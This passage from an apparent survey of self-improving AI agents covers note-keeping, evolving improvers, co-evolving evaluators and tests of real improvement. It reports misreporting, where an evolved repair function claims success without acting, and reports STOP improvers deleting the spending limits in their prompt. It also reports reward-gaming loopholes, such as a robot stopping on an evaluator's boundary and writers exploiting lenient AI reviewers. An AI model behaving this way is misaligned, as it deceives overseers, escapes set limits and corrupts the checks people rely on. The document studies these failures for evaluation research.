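Reading the code is no substitute for such tests. Wang and colleagues inspected some of the changes by hand and highlighted one that seemed to help the agent refine its own modifications over several rounds. That change includes a function described as repairing errors automatically and reporting whether it fixed them. In the published code, when a software module is missing, the function only writes a message that it "would attempt to install" the module, and then reports success. Other agents saved records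 of their changes in files, and the records of later changes included those files, until the nested records were very hard to read. Descendants would inherit both problems, though neither would necessarily lower the score of the version that introduced it.

### Rewarding a note for what it does later

Notes create the same conflict between the current session and its successors. Suppose a developer trains an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the current task and also penalizes long runs, training will teach the agent not to write notes for the next session.

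The problem doesn't arise when the agent that writes a note also benefits from it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains small models to keep notes in ordinary files during a task too long for their context. The agent writes a fact down, loses it from its context, and reads it again later in the same task, so the reward for the task covers both the writing and the reading. The study leaves memory across separate tasks to future work. In that case, the reward for writing a note has to come from a later session.

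Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, do this with pairs of similar tasks, in a method called SAGE. While solving the first task, the agent writes program functions and saves the ones that run without errors. On the second task it can call them. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the ordinary rewards, each between 0 and 1, the rewards used in training are

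$$R^1 = r^1 + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + b.$$

The bonus $b$ is 1 if the agent solves the second task using a function from the first, and 0 otherwise. A session that solves its own task therefore earns 2 if it also leaves a useful function, and 1 if it doesn't.

On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the SAGE agent completed all three tasks in 34 of 56 scenarios (60.7%), compared with 29 (51.8%) for an agent trained on ordinary rewards without a library. The SAGE agent also wrote 59% less text. These results don't show how much the bonus contributed, because the SAGE agent also had the library and an earlier round of training on examples from stronger models. In the main tests, it was told which earlier tasks belonged to the same scenario, so it never had to find the right function among hundreds.

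The bonus also has a loophole. An agent earns it when the second session uses the function and succeeds, even if the function was unnecessary. The agent could therefore earn the bonus by writing trivial functions and calling them in tasks it would have solved anyway.

### Training a separate note-keeper

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, use longer sequences and separate the agent that does the tasks from the model that keeps the notes. The first, called the executor, never changes. Training changes only the second, the curator. Each note is a text file that describes a skill and when to use it. One round of training works like this:

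1. The system takes a group of related tasks, ten for household chores or online shopping, and an empty collection of notes.
2. The executor attempts a task with up to five notes that a keyword search has found.
3. The curator reads the record of the attempt, an estimate by the executor's own model of whether it succeeded, and related notes. It then adds, rewrites or deletes notes.
4. The executor moves on to the next task with the changed notes, and so on to the end of the group.
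5. The system repeats the whole sequence eight times from the same start. Training makes the curator's choices more likely if they came from a sequence with an above-average reward, and less likely if the reward was below average.

The reward for a sequence $G$ is

$$r = \frac{1}{|G| - 1} \sum_{i=2}^{|G|} s_i \;+\; r_{\text{valid}} \;+\; 0.1\, r_{\text{quality}} \;+\; 0.05\, r_{\text{short}},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the executor solves task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The sum leaves out the first task because no notes exist yet. The other terms reward edits that the system can carry out, notes that another model judges to be useful, and a collection much shorter than the records it came from. These three give the curator some feedback that doesn't depend on later tasks.

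Ouyang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both executor and curator in training. The executor completed 47.9% of ALFWorld's household chores without notes, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with the trained one. With the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as an untrained curator, the same executor completed only 50.7%. The trained curator also helped executors it hadn't been trained with. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the executor, the score was 70.7% with the untrained curator and 80.2% with the trained one. On the WebShop shopping tasks, the small executor's score rose from 13.6% to 16.5%.

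These are averages of three runs. The result of 61.2% has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, but training raised the score on every executor and benchmark, so its benefit is fairly well supported. The benefit of grouping related tasks is less certain. When the researchers trained the curator on random sequences, the score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, which is within the usual spread between runs. The test was also mild, because ALFWorld has only six types of chore and a random sequence of ten must contain some repeats. The researchers never removed the reward from later tasks altogether, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the quality judge and the other immediate rewards.

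Early in training, the curator mostly added notes. Later it rewrote existing notes much more often, but still rarely deleted any. The earlier experiments on shared memories found that repeated rewriting can ruin good lessons, but those models weren't trained with rewards for rewrites that helped later tasks. The trained curator learned from sequences of about ten tasks, so it is unclear whether its notes would survive hundreds of updates.

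### Delay, noise and unclear causes

A reward from later tasks takes a long time to arrive. Eight sequences of ten chores require 80 attempts and yield only one comparison of eight ways to keep notes. Training the SkillOS curator took 16 high-end processors about three days for the household chores and five days for shopping. In daily use the wait may be worse. If a note describes a bug that appears at the end of the month, it could be weeks before anyone can tell whether the note helps.

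Any particular note is also irrelevant to most later sessions. Suppose a note matters in one session in ten, and raises the chance of success in those sessions from 50% to 90%. Over all sessions, the success rate rises only from 50% to 54%. A developer would need about 2,400 sessions with the note and 2,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the developer could test only sessions where the note matters, about 20 with it and 20 without it would be enough. This is the best argument for grouping related tasks, even if the SkillOS experiment was too small to confirm it.

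Even when an improvement is clear, it can be hard to tell what caused it. In SkillOS, all edits in a sequence get the same credit. If a sequence did well because of one excellent note, training also encourages the nine other sets of edits, including the harmful ones. It even encourages the edits made after the tenth task, which no later task in the group could have used. The clade estimate has the same problem. If Q's two children did well because GPT-5 happened to find a good fix twice, Q gets credit for an improvement that might have happened just as easily starting from P. A cleaner measure is improvement@k, which records how much an improver raises a fixed starting agent's performance within $k$ changes.

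One remedy is to keep more of the system fixed. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the model that writes the memory, because if the model that reads it also learned, nobody could tell which of the two caused an improvement. *EASE* (2026) uses the same executor and tasks within each comparison, so that a note doesn't score higher just because a stronger model read it. It changes the executor between comparisons, so the note-keeper has to learn what each kind of executor needs.

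A system can also test a single note directly. In *SkillMentor* (2026), the agent retries a failed task with a proposed skill and adds the skill to its collection only if the retry succeeds. The system later deletes a skill if fewer than 5% of the tasks it was retrieved for succeeded. *DAEDALUS* (2026) requires more than one success before it keeps an insight, so a lucky retry is less likely to count. These checks give faster and clearer feedback than a long sequence does. But a note that fixes the task it came from may still be useless or harmful elsewhere, so it also needs testing on different tasks.

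*All-in-One Memory* (2026) uses a separate model to score each change to the memory as soon as the agent makes it. An earlier method, Mem-T, instead uses later results to score the changes that came before them. An immediate score clearly applies to one change and comes with little delay, but it measures predicted usefulness rather than actual usefulness. SkillOS combines both methods and gives the model's score a tenth of the weight of the later results.

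*Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) avoids the delay by writing no lesson in advance. It stores the records of past tasks, and a trained model turns them into advice only when a new task arrives. That task's result then immediately provides the reward for the advice. From the same stored record, the model produced instructions for one task on heating a potato before putting it in the fridge, and advice for another on checking where to put a newspaper. Writing the lesson beforehand would have meant choosing one of these uses. But the system has to interpret old records again for every task, and a person who wants to check what a successor will read can inspect only the records, because the advice doesn't exist yet.

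## Letting the agent change how it improves itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes each change works from a fixed prompt that asks for a plan to improve the agent's coding ability. A designer could add a second improver to improve the first, but the second would itself be fixed unless a third improved it, and so on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this regress in *Hyperagents* by making the improver part of the program it edits.

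A fixed prompt does limited harm to a coding agent, because rewriting a harness is itself programming. This overlap between the task and self-improvement is a special case. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but gets no better at finding faults in its own code.

Even in coding, the benefit of letting the improver change varies a lot between experiments. With a fixed improver, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, though on a smaller budget. In *SelfSearch* (2026), a newer system, fixing the improver lowered the mean score on the same benchmark by only 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with DeepSeek.

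### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) applied an improver to its own code. The improver $I$ is a short program that takes a scoring function $u$, a solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution $I(u, s, L)$ intended to be better than $s$. The first version prompts the model for several improved solutions and returns the one with the highest score.

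An improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the solution that needs improving. It then needs a score of its own, which is the average result it achieves on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

The second equation is the self-improvement step: version $t-1$ of the improver receives its own code and returns version $t$.

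The test task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits adds up to an odd or even number, and a few labels are wrong. A program has to work out the labels of new strings. The average score on held-out puzzles rose over the first rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Each version of the improver writes the next one, so a model that damages the improver has to continue with the damaged version.

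Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five new tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

Two of their observations also apply to later systems. First, a version that is better at the tasks is not always better at improving itself, so progress within a run can be uneven. Second, when the researchers wrote the spending limits into the improver's prompt, later versions removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not editing.

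### One program that contains its own improver

A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts: a *task agent*, which does the work, and an improver, which the paper calls the meta agent. The search uses an archive and works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's own improver decides what to change and may edit the whole program, including the improver itself.

The improver can change prompts, tools, memory, how the program reads the model's answers, and its own instructions. In the main experiments, it can't change the foundation model, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of rounds, or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the parent rule fixed to see what the changing improver contributed.

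The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its improver gets the locations of the code and earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

One set of runs covered two fields at once. In the first, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper. In the second, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search the robot had to walk. In the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which requires a reward that teaches it to jump. These are median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 rounds:

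| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand for these fields | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every other system in the table except the one whose prompt was rewritten by hand. The most cautious reading is that an editable improver saved a person the work of adapting the prompt to each field. In coding, where the original prompt already fits, the editable improver brought no advantage. Hyperagents scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7%.

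The zeros in the paper review column are misleading. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure rather than a lack of ability. One version that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so conferences had accepted about half of them. An agent that learned only to write "accept" in the right format would score about 0.5, so most of the rise to 0.710 could come from the format alone. The fixed improver's median of 0.0 probably means that in most runs it never even corrected the format. It was a very weak improver to begin with, so one that could change had a lot of room to do better.

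### Measuring the improver by itself

A better final agent doesn't prove that the improver got better, because the same improver may simply have had more rounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore define *improvement@k*, which measures how far an improver can raise a given task agent in $k$ attempts. For an improver $M$ and a starting task agent $A$,

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \{A^1, \dots, A^k\}} S(A') - S(A),$$

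where $A^1$ to $A^k$ are the task agents that $M$ produces from $A$ and its descendants, and $S$ is the test score. In practice, the system picks the best agent on separate validation tasks and then reports its test score. $M$ stays the same throughout, so the measure covers only its skill at improving task agents, not at improving itself. If an improver takes a task agent from 40% to 55% within 50 attempts, its improvement@50 is 0.15. A rise from 0% to 15% would count the same, although it is usually much easier.

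The main experiment tests whether an improver that developed in one field is useful in another. The new field was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the agent has to give the same one of four grades as a human expert. The experiment had three steps:

1. From each of five finished runs on paper review and robot rewards, the researchers picked one agent to transfer.
2. They sorted the code changes it had inherited by file. Removing all changes to the improver left only the evolved task agent, and removing all changes to the task agent left only the evolved improver.
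3. They ran 50 rounds on mathematics grading from each starting point, with the improver fixed.

To choose the agents in step 1, they used a measure related to metaproductivity. For an agent $i$ with descendants $D_i$, it is

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{j \in D_i} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,d(i,j)},$$

where $\alpha$ is an agent's score and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. A child that scores 10 points more than the agent adds 6 points to the sum, and a grandchild that scores 10 more adds 3.6. The discount favours agents that led to gains quickly, because a gain many generations later has less to do with the original agent.

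| What they transferred | Median improvement@50 | The five runs, lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Just the task agent | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Just the improver | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The paper's best evidence is the comparison between runs that transferred just the improver and runs that transferred neither part. The worst run with the improver gained 0.55, and the best run with neither part gained 0.13. If the improver made no difference, the chance of all five runs with it beating all five without it would be 1 in 252. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with its hand-adapted prompt gained nothing when transferred in the same way, so the skill in those runs seems to have been in the prompt that people wrote.

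Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one over a whole run does not show that later improvers are better. Showing that requires a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same agent with the same budget. The rows for "neither part" and "just the improver" are very close to a swap test, but they equalize only the number of rounds, not the compute, since an evolved improver may call the model more often within a round.

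The format problem affects this experiment too, because the task agents again started at 0.0. According to a prompt from one evolved grader, about 35% of the solutions are fully correct. If so, a grader that always answered "correct" in the right format would score about 0.35. ProofAutoGrader, a grader people wrote for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. The transferred improvers therefore turned a broken grader into one nearly as good as a careful human design, in a field that was new to them. This is useful, but the experiment can't show whether they would also beat the original improver when starting from a grader that already works.

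### Trackers and notes that nobody asked for

The agents built tools for record-keeping, although the improver's instruction didn't mention it. One tool, a performance tracker, saves each generation's score with its field and the time. It also calculates a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. Another tool stores notes in `memory.json`, which later generations read before they change anything.

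The notes contain diagnoses and plans as well as scores, much like a good handoff note. One entry compares two versions of the paper reviewer. Generation 55 was right 63% of the time but accepted only a quarter of the papers, while generation 64 was right 61% of the time and was more balanced. The entry ends with a plan: "Need to combine gen55's critical reasoning with gen64's balance." According to a later entry, generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and a third entry contains stricter criteria to fix this.

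The improvers changed in other ways too. One began to check whether the agent gave nearly the same answer to every paper. Another adjusted its plans to the number of rounds left. It planned fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and only cautious fixes in the last two.

These records can contain errors, like any other consolidated memory. The entry about generation 64 gives 53% as the share of papers the reviewer accepted, which fits the other figures in the entry. A later summary of the same results gives 53% as the share it rejected. This small mistake makes a slightly lenient reviewer look slightly strict in a summary meant to guide the next adjustment.

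Zhang and colleagues credit the trackers and memory with much of the transfer, but they base this on reading the code, not on rerunning the experiment without the memory. *SelfSearch* ran a similar test in coding. Without access to the records of earlier self-improvement rounds, its agents scored 2.1 points lower with GPT and 2.9 lower with DeepSeek, about as much as they lost with a fixed improver. Such records seem to help, but not nearly enough to account for a gain of 0.62.

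### Whether improvement speeds up

If better improvers kept producing better improvers, progress should accelerate, and an agent that starts with an evolved improver should pull further ahead over time. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 200-round runs on mathematics grading, in which the improver could keep changing. Runs that started from a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the bare program, but the difference is not statistically significant.

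The earlier experiment makes this result look even more like a plateau. With the transferred improver fixed, the agent reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. Another 150 rounds and the freedom to change the improver raised the median by only 0.01. The inherited improver gave the agent a head start, but the bare program almost caught up. The paper says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. It reports that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggests that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason.

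Starting from a better task agent did lead to a higher score. When the researchers combined ProofAutoGrader with a transferred improver, 200 rounds raised ProofAutoGrader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the harder full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested for acceleration more directly, with what it calls the ignition test. An agent produced by 50 rounds of self-improvement took over running the improvement loop, and the paper compared it with the human-designed agent that had run the loop before. Both started with the same agent to improve and had three runs of 50 steps. The results varied so much between runs that the paper does not claim either was better, only that the new agent showed no obvious loss of ability in the role.

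### Letting the selection rule change

The rule for picking parents is one of the parts that stayed fixed in the main Hyperagents experiments. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite it. The system began by picking parents at random, and from then on the newest agent's code made the choice. The scores are medians of the average over paper review and robot rewards:

| Rule for picking parents | Test score | 95% interval |
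|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Fixed rule designed by people | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is significant, so the code is more informative than the scores. Within a few rounds, all five runs had replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a textbook method. It adds a bonus to each agent's score and shrinks the bonus as the agent has more children, so that the system also tries neglected agents. Later versions added terms for variety and recent progress, which Zhang and colleagues suspect made the rules too complicated and sensitive.

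Letting the agent edit the rule for picking parents saves people from having to design one, and the agent can change the rule when a search gets stuck. But it also makes two runs harder to compare, because if their rules differ, a better result may come from a more effective search as well as from better agents or a better improver. A single bad rule from the newest agent can also waste the rounds that follow.

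### Letting the evaluator change

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) divide the field mainly by evaluator. Nearly all the papers are about systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. Systems that improve themselves without any human review are rare throughout the field. Of these, Chen, Wang and Qu consider the ones that rewrite their own definition of "better" the most consequential.

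A designer may need an evaluator that changes when there is no benchmark. For example, many datasets record which papers human reviewers accepted, so a system can test an AI reviewer against those decisions. No comparable benchmark exists for an AI that writes papers, and the AI reviewer may be the only practical judge of its work. If that reviewer never changes, the writer can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

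The *Red Queen Gödel Machine* improves the two together. It takes its name from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, combine editable improvers with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, and divide the search into periods:

1. During a period, one frozen reviewer grades all the writers. The system meanwhile develops new reviewers and tests them on papers with known human decisions. This fixed set is called the *anchor*.
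2. At the end of the period, the reviewer with the best cautious estimate on the anchor takes over. In a tie the old one stays.
3. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers, and the new reviewer grades them again only if the search returns to their writers.
4. The system can also collect the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted, and reward future reviewers for rejecting them.

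Step 3 prevents the system from adding up marks from two different judges. Step 4 is there because AI reviewers tend to be lenient towards AI writing. One reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. After step 4, the new reviewer accepted roughly 30% of each. But it agreed with the human decisions on only 80% of papers, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer.

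The clearest gain is in paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the Red Queen system's writer, compared with 21.8% from a system that had a fixed reviewer and used about the same amount of computing. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run and might have favored its papers, but the lead is similar without that reviewer, at 42.0% to 25.7%. No human experts read the papers.

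In other fields the gains are smaller than they look. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen system passed 82.1% of held-out tasks (23 of 28) and the comparison system passed 75.0% (21 of 28). In proof writing, its best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a human-designed prover at 4.07. Without the grader that evolved alongside it, the agent scored slightly below the prover (4.03 against 4.08).

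It is also doubtful that the evolving code reviewer caused the gain on DeepSWE. Iacob and colleagues checked each reviewer's verdicts against the real test results. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80% of the failing patches, so their grades gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer rejected most failing patches, but it also rejected 65% of the correct ones, and the system had already produced the winning coder before that reviewer came into use. The gain may have come more from code that the coder and reviewer share, which most of the accepted changes affected.

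When the evaluator changes, scores from different periods cannot be compared directly. A writer whose acceptance rate drops from 90% to 60% may be as good as before but have a stricter reviewer. Iacob and colleagues can therefore name an overall winner only for roles with an anchor, such as reviewers and coders. For writers and provers, they pick a winner in each period and have outside judges compare the winners afterwards.

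Scores from different runs have the same problem, because each run measures progress with its own evaluator. In one test with a fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writer's validation papers were accepted by the end, compared with 90% in the full system. But the fixed reviewer agreed with human decisions only 78% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full system's reviewer, so the perfect acceptance rate mainly shows that the fixed reviewer had stopped telling good papers from bad.

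The anchor keeps the standard from drifting freely, but it also limits how far an evaluator can improve. If the evaluator noticed a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed, its verdict would count as a mistake under the anchor.

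## Testing whether successive versions have really improved

A rising score can mislead even if the evaluator never changes, and "improvement" can mean several things. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that a developer might make about a self-improving system. Each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The final agent is better | Score the first and final agents on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets |
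| Gains build up over rounds | Score the versions kept along the way on the same held-out tasks |
| The process works when rerun | Run the whole loop at least twice from the start, and score each result on held-out tasks |
| The improver has become better | Run a swap test between an earlier and a later improver |
| Improver gains are themselves growing | Repeat the swap test over a stated number of rounds, and report the total cost |

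A later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, an improver may get better even though the agent's own score has stopped rising. A loop whose improver never changes can still satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems satisfy only those.

### The final agent is better

Suppose a system makes 80 versions of an agent, and each truly solves half of all tasks, so nothing has improved. If the system scores each version on 60 tasks, with independent errors, the standard error of each score is about 6.5 percentage points. Most versions will score between 43% and 57%, but the highest score will average about 65%, or 39 tasks out of 60. This is *selection inflation*, which happens because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors versions that got lucky.

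The run's history would look convincing too. If no two scores tie, the expected number of times that a version beats all earlier ones is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{80} \approx 4.$$

A chart of the best score so far would therefore climb from about 50% to 65% in roughly four steps, much like a chart of real progress. The false gain grows with the number of versions the system scores. The best of 10 would average about 60%, and the best of 1,000 about 71%.

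Real versions share most of their code and are tested on the same tasks, so their errors partly coincide and the inflation is usually smaller. A developer can estimate the inflation by running the same loop with changes that can't help, such as reworded comments in the code, because any gain measured in that run is false.

Held-out tasks correct the inflation because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to them. On 60 tasks that played no part in the choice, the winner's expected score is 50%. The standard error of a single result is still 6.5 points, but it falls to 2.5 points with 400 tasks.

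The correction weakens as soon as the developer uses the held-out tasks to choose between versions. If the developer tries five finalists on the same 60 held-out tasks and reports the best score, the expected result is already between 57% and 58%. If the developer tries all 80 versions, it is back at 65%. The held-out score also inflates, though more slowly, when someone looks at it, adjusts the system and tests again.

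*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found this kind of inflation in searches for better harnesses. The searches chose harnesses by their scores on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the chosen harnesses scored over 10 points lower. Majority voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points. The 2025 problems were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the chosen harnesses lost about twice as much. The harnesses also scored lower than first reported on the 2024 problems when the researchers retested them with ten repeats instead of three.

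Testing on new tasks doesn't help if the grader has the same flaws as the score that guided the search. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the share of a model's answers approved by its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In a robotics project, each accepted change had passed trials on new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator drew a sphere around the target, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

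### When a new version may replace the old one

A system that runs for 80 rounds has to decide many times whether to keep a change, and new held-out tasks for every decision would be expensive. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method called REUSE, which uses one protected set of tasks throughout. The improver may study separate development tasks as much as it likes. From the protected set, it learns only which change the system promoted, if any, and never a score. One round works like this:

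1. The improver proposes $K$ candidates, using the development tasks and the earlier decisions.
2. The system runs each candidate and the current version on the protected tasks. It counts the tasks that only the candidate solves, $n_+$, and those that only the current version solves, $n_-$.
3. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these disagreements with a probability of at most one half. The system calculates how likely $n_+$ or more wins would then be.
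4. It promotes a candidate only if that probability is below a threshold. If several qualify, it takes the one with the largest average gain.
5. It tells the improver only the decision.

The threshold is a fixed share of an error budget. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions, each comparison gets a budget of

$$\frac{\alpha}{K H} \cdot \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}, \qquad \text{where } H = \binom{t-1}{p} K^p.$$

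$\alpha$ is the accepted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, and $H$ counts the possible decision histories with $p$ promotions. The improver can learn about the protected tasks only through that history, so each history fixes in advance which candidates it would propose next. REUSE divides $\alpha$ among all the comparisons that could have come up, including those that never did. An ordinary correction for repeated testing does not account for how the candidates depend on earlier decisions.

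Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every version promoted during the run has a higher true average score than the one it replaced on the kind of tasks that the protected set represents. The set must be a random sample that had no influence on the search, so a foundation model that had memorized the benchmark in training would break the guarantee.

The guarantee requires a lot of test data. Suppose $\alpha = 5\%$, each round has one candidate, and each budget is split evenly between the promotion test and a running lower bound on the total gain. In the first round, a candidate that wins 16 of 20 disagreements qualifies. In round 80, after four promotions, a candidate would have to win 44 disagreements without losing any. That is practically impossible on a 60-task benchmark, so REUSE suits large test sets or short searches.

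The experiments used a large set. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, spent 200 rounds improving a program that predicts what type of forest grows on a piece of land, with up to eight candidates per round. With 2,000 protected examples and 30 runs per rule, the results were:

| Promotion rule | True gain, points | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each round | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
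| Modelled on SICA | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 |
| Equal error budget for every comparison | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues estimated the true gains on 50,000 separate examples. REUSE did much better than the equal division, probably because it uses more of its error budget early, when large improvements are still easy to find. But simply taking the highest score led to an equally good final program, although about a fifth of its promotions were false. The false promotions evidently did little lasting damage here, but they could matter more in a system where a person reviews every promotion, or where a bad change makes later ones harder. The experiments didn't include an agent that rewrites its own harness.

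The worst case that REUSE guards against may also be rare. Earlier studies of ImageNet, an image benchmark, and Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, found less overfitting from reused test sets than is theoretically possible.

Even a valid decision to promote a new version shows improvement only on the tasks tested. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) adds an allowance for the mismatch between the evaluation and real use. If a developer has reason to think the benchmark could overstate a gain by up to 3 points, a new version should have to beat the old one by more than 3 points.

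### What plain search achieves with the same compute

A final agent can also be better only because the system tried many things, not because it built on earlier versions. To check this, a developer has to compare the system with a simpler method that uses the same amount of computing.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did so on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve at a command line. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task. In parallel sampling, the unchanged agent makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, it reviews its previous attempt before trying again. In harness evolution, a model rewrites the shared harness after each round of attempts. The scores are averages over three models:

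| Method | Without tests | With tests, solved in any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Harness evolution came last of the three search methods in both columns. With one attempt per task, the best evolved harness scored 69.7%, so most of its apparent gain in the last column came from making five attempts.

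The main benefit of a better harness is that later tasks can use it without another search, which the table doesn't show. To test for this benefit, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. A test with 34 tasks could miss a modest gain, and five rounds is a short search compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80. Still, a developer who had seen only the 79.0% would have expected a much better result.

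Rewriting the harness improved scores in long games where the agent has to discover the rules and gets feedback throughout. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agent adapted its harness to one game at a time, so these results don't show that a successor would benefit in a different game.

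Gideoni and colleagues tested an even simpler alternative to evolution. They had a model write 50 harnesses independently and kept the best. They compared this harness with one from ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs over many generations. After ten repeats, the evolved harness had a 49% chance of beating the other in a single run. This result suggests trying the search without inheritance before crediting inheritance for a gain.

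### Gains build up over rounds

To show that gains accumulate, a developer has to test intermediate versions on held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system that improves a model that reads heart recordings. On the tasks that guided its changes, the error rate fell from 39.6% to 21.3% in three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the gain was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, and scores fell on three of the seven in the last round. Testing only at the end would have shown a large total gain without showing that improvement had almost stopped.

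*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. The agent sees one score while it works, but the system chooses between versions using a second score that the agent never sees. Every version gets the same amount of money per task, so none can score higher by spending more.

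Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The system used that score to choose which rewrites to accept, so some of the rise could come from choosing rewrites that scored well by chance. The researchers therefore tested the original, version 47 and the final version, 85, on four outside benchmarks. Both later versions beat the original on all four, which is good evidence that the system improved on its starting point. But version 85 was best on two of the benchmarks and version 47 on the other two, so it is unclear whether the last two accepted rewrites brought any general improvement.

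The final agent contains a rule against selection inflation, which penalizes a solution whose score looks like a lucky exception. When the researchers replayed the agent's past decisions, they found that the rule had never changed a choice, because the penalty doesn't change how the solutions rank. Since such a rule doesn't affect the agent's results, a score that measures only results won't lead the system to remove it.

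### The process works when rerun

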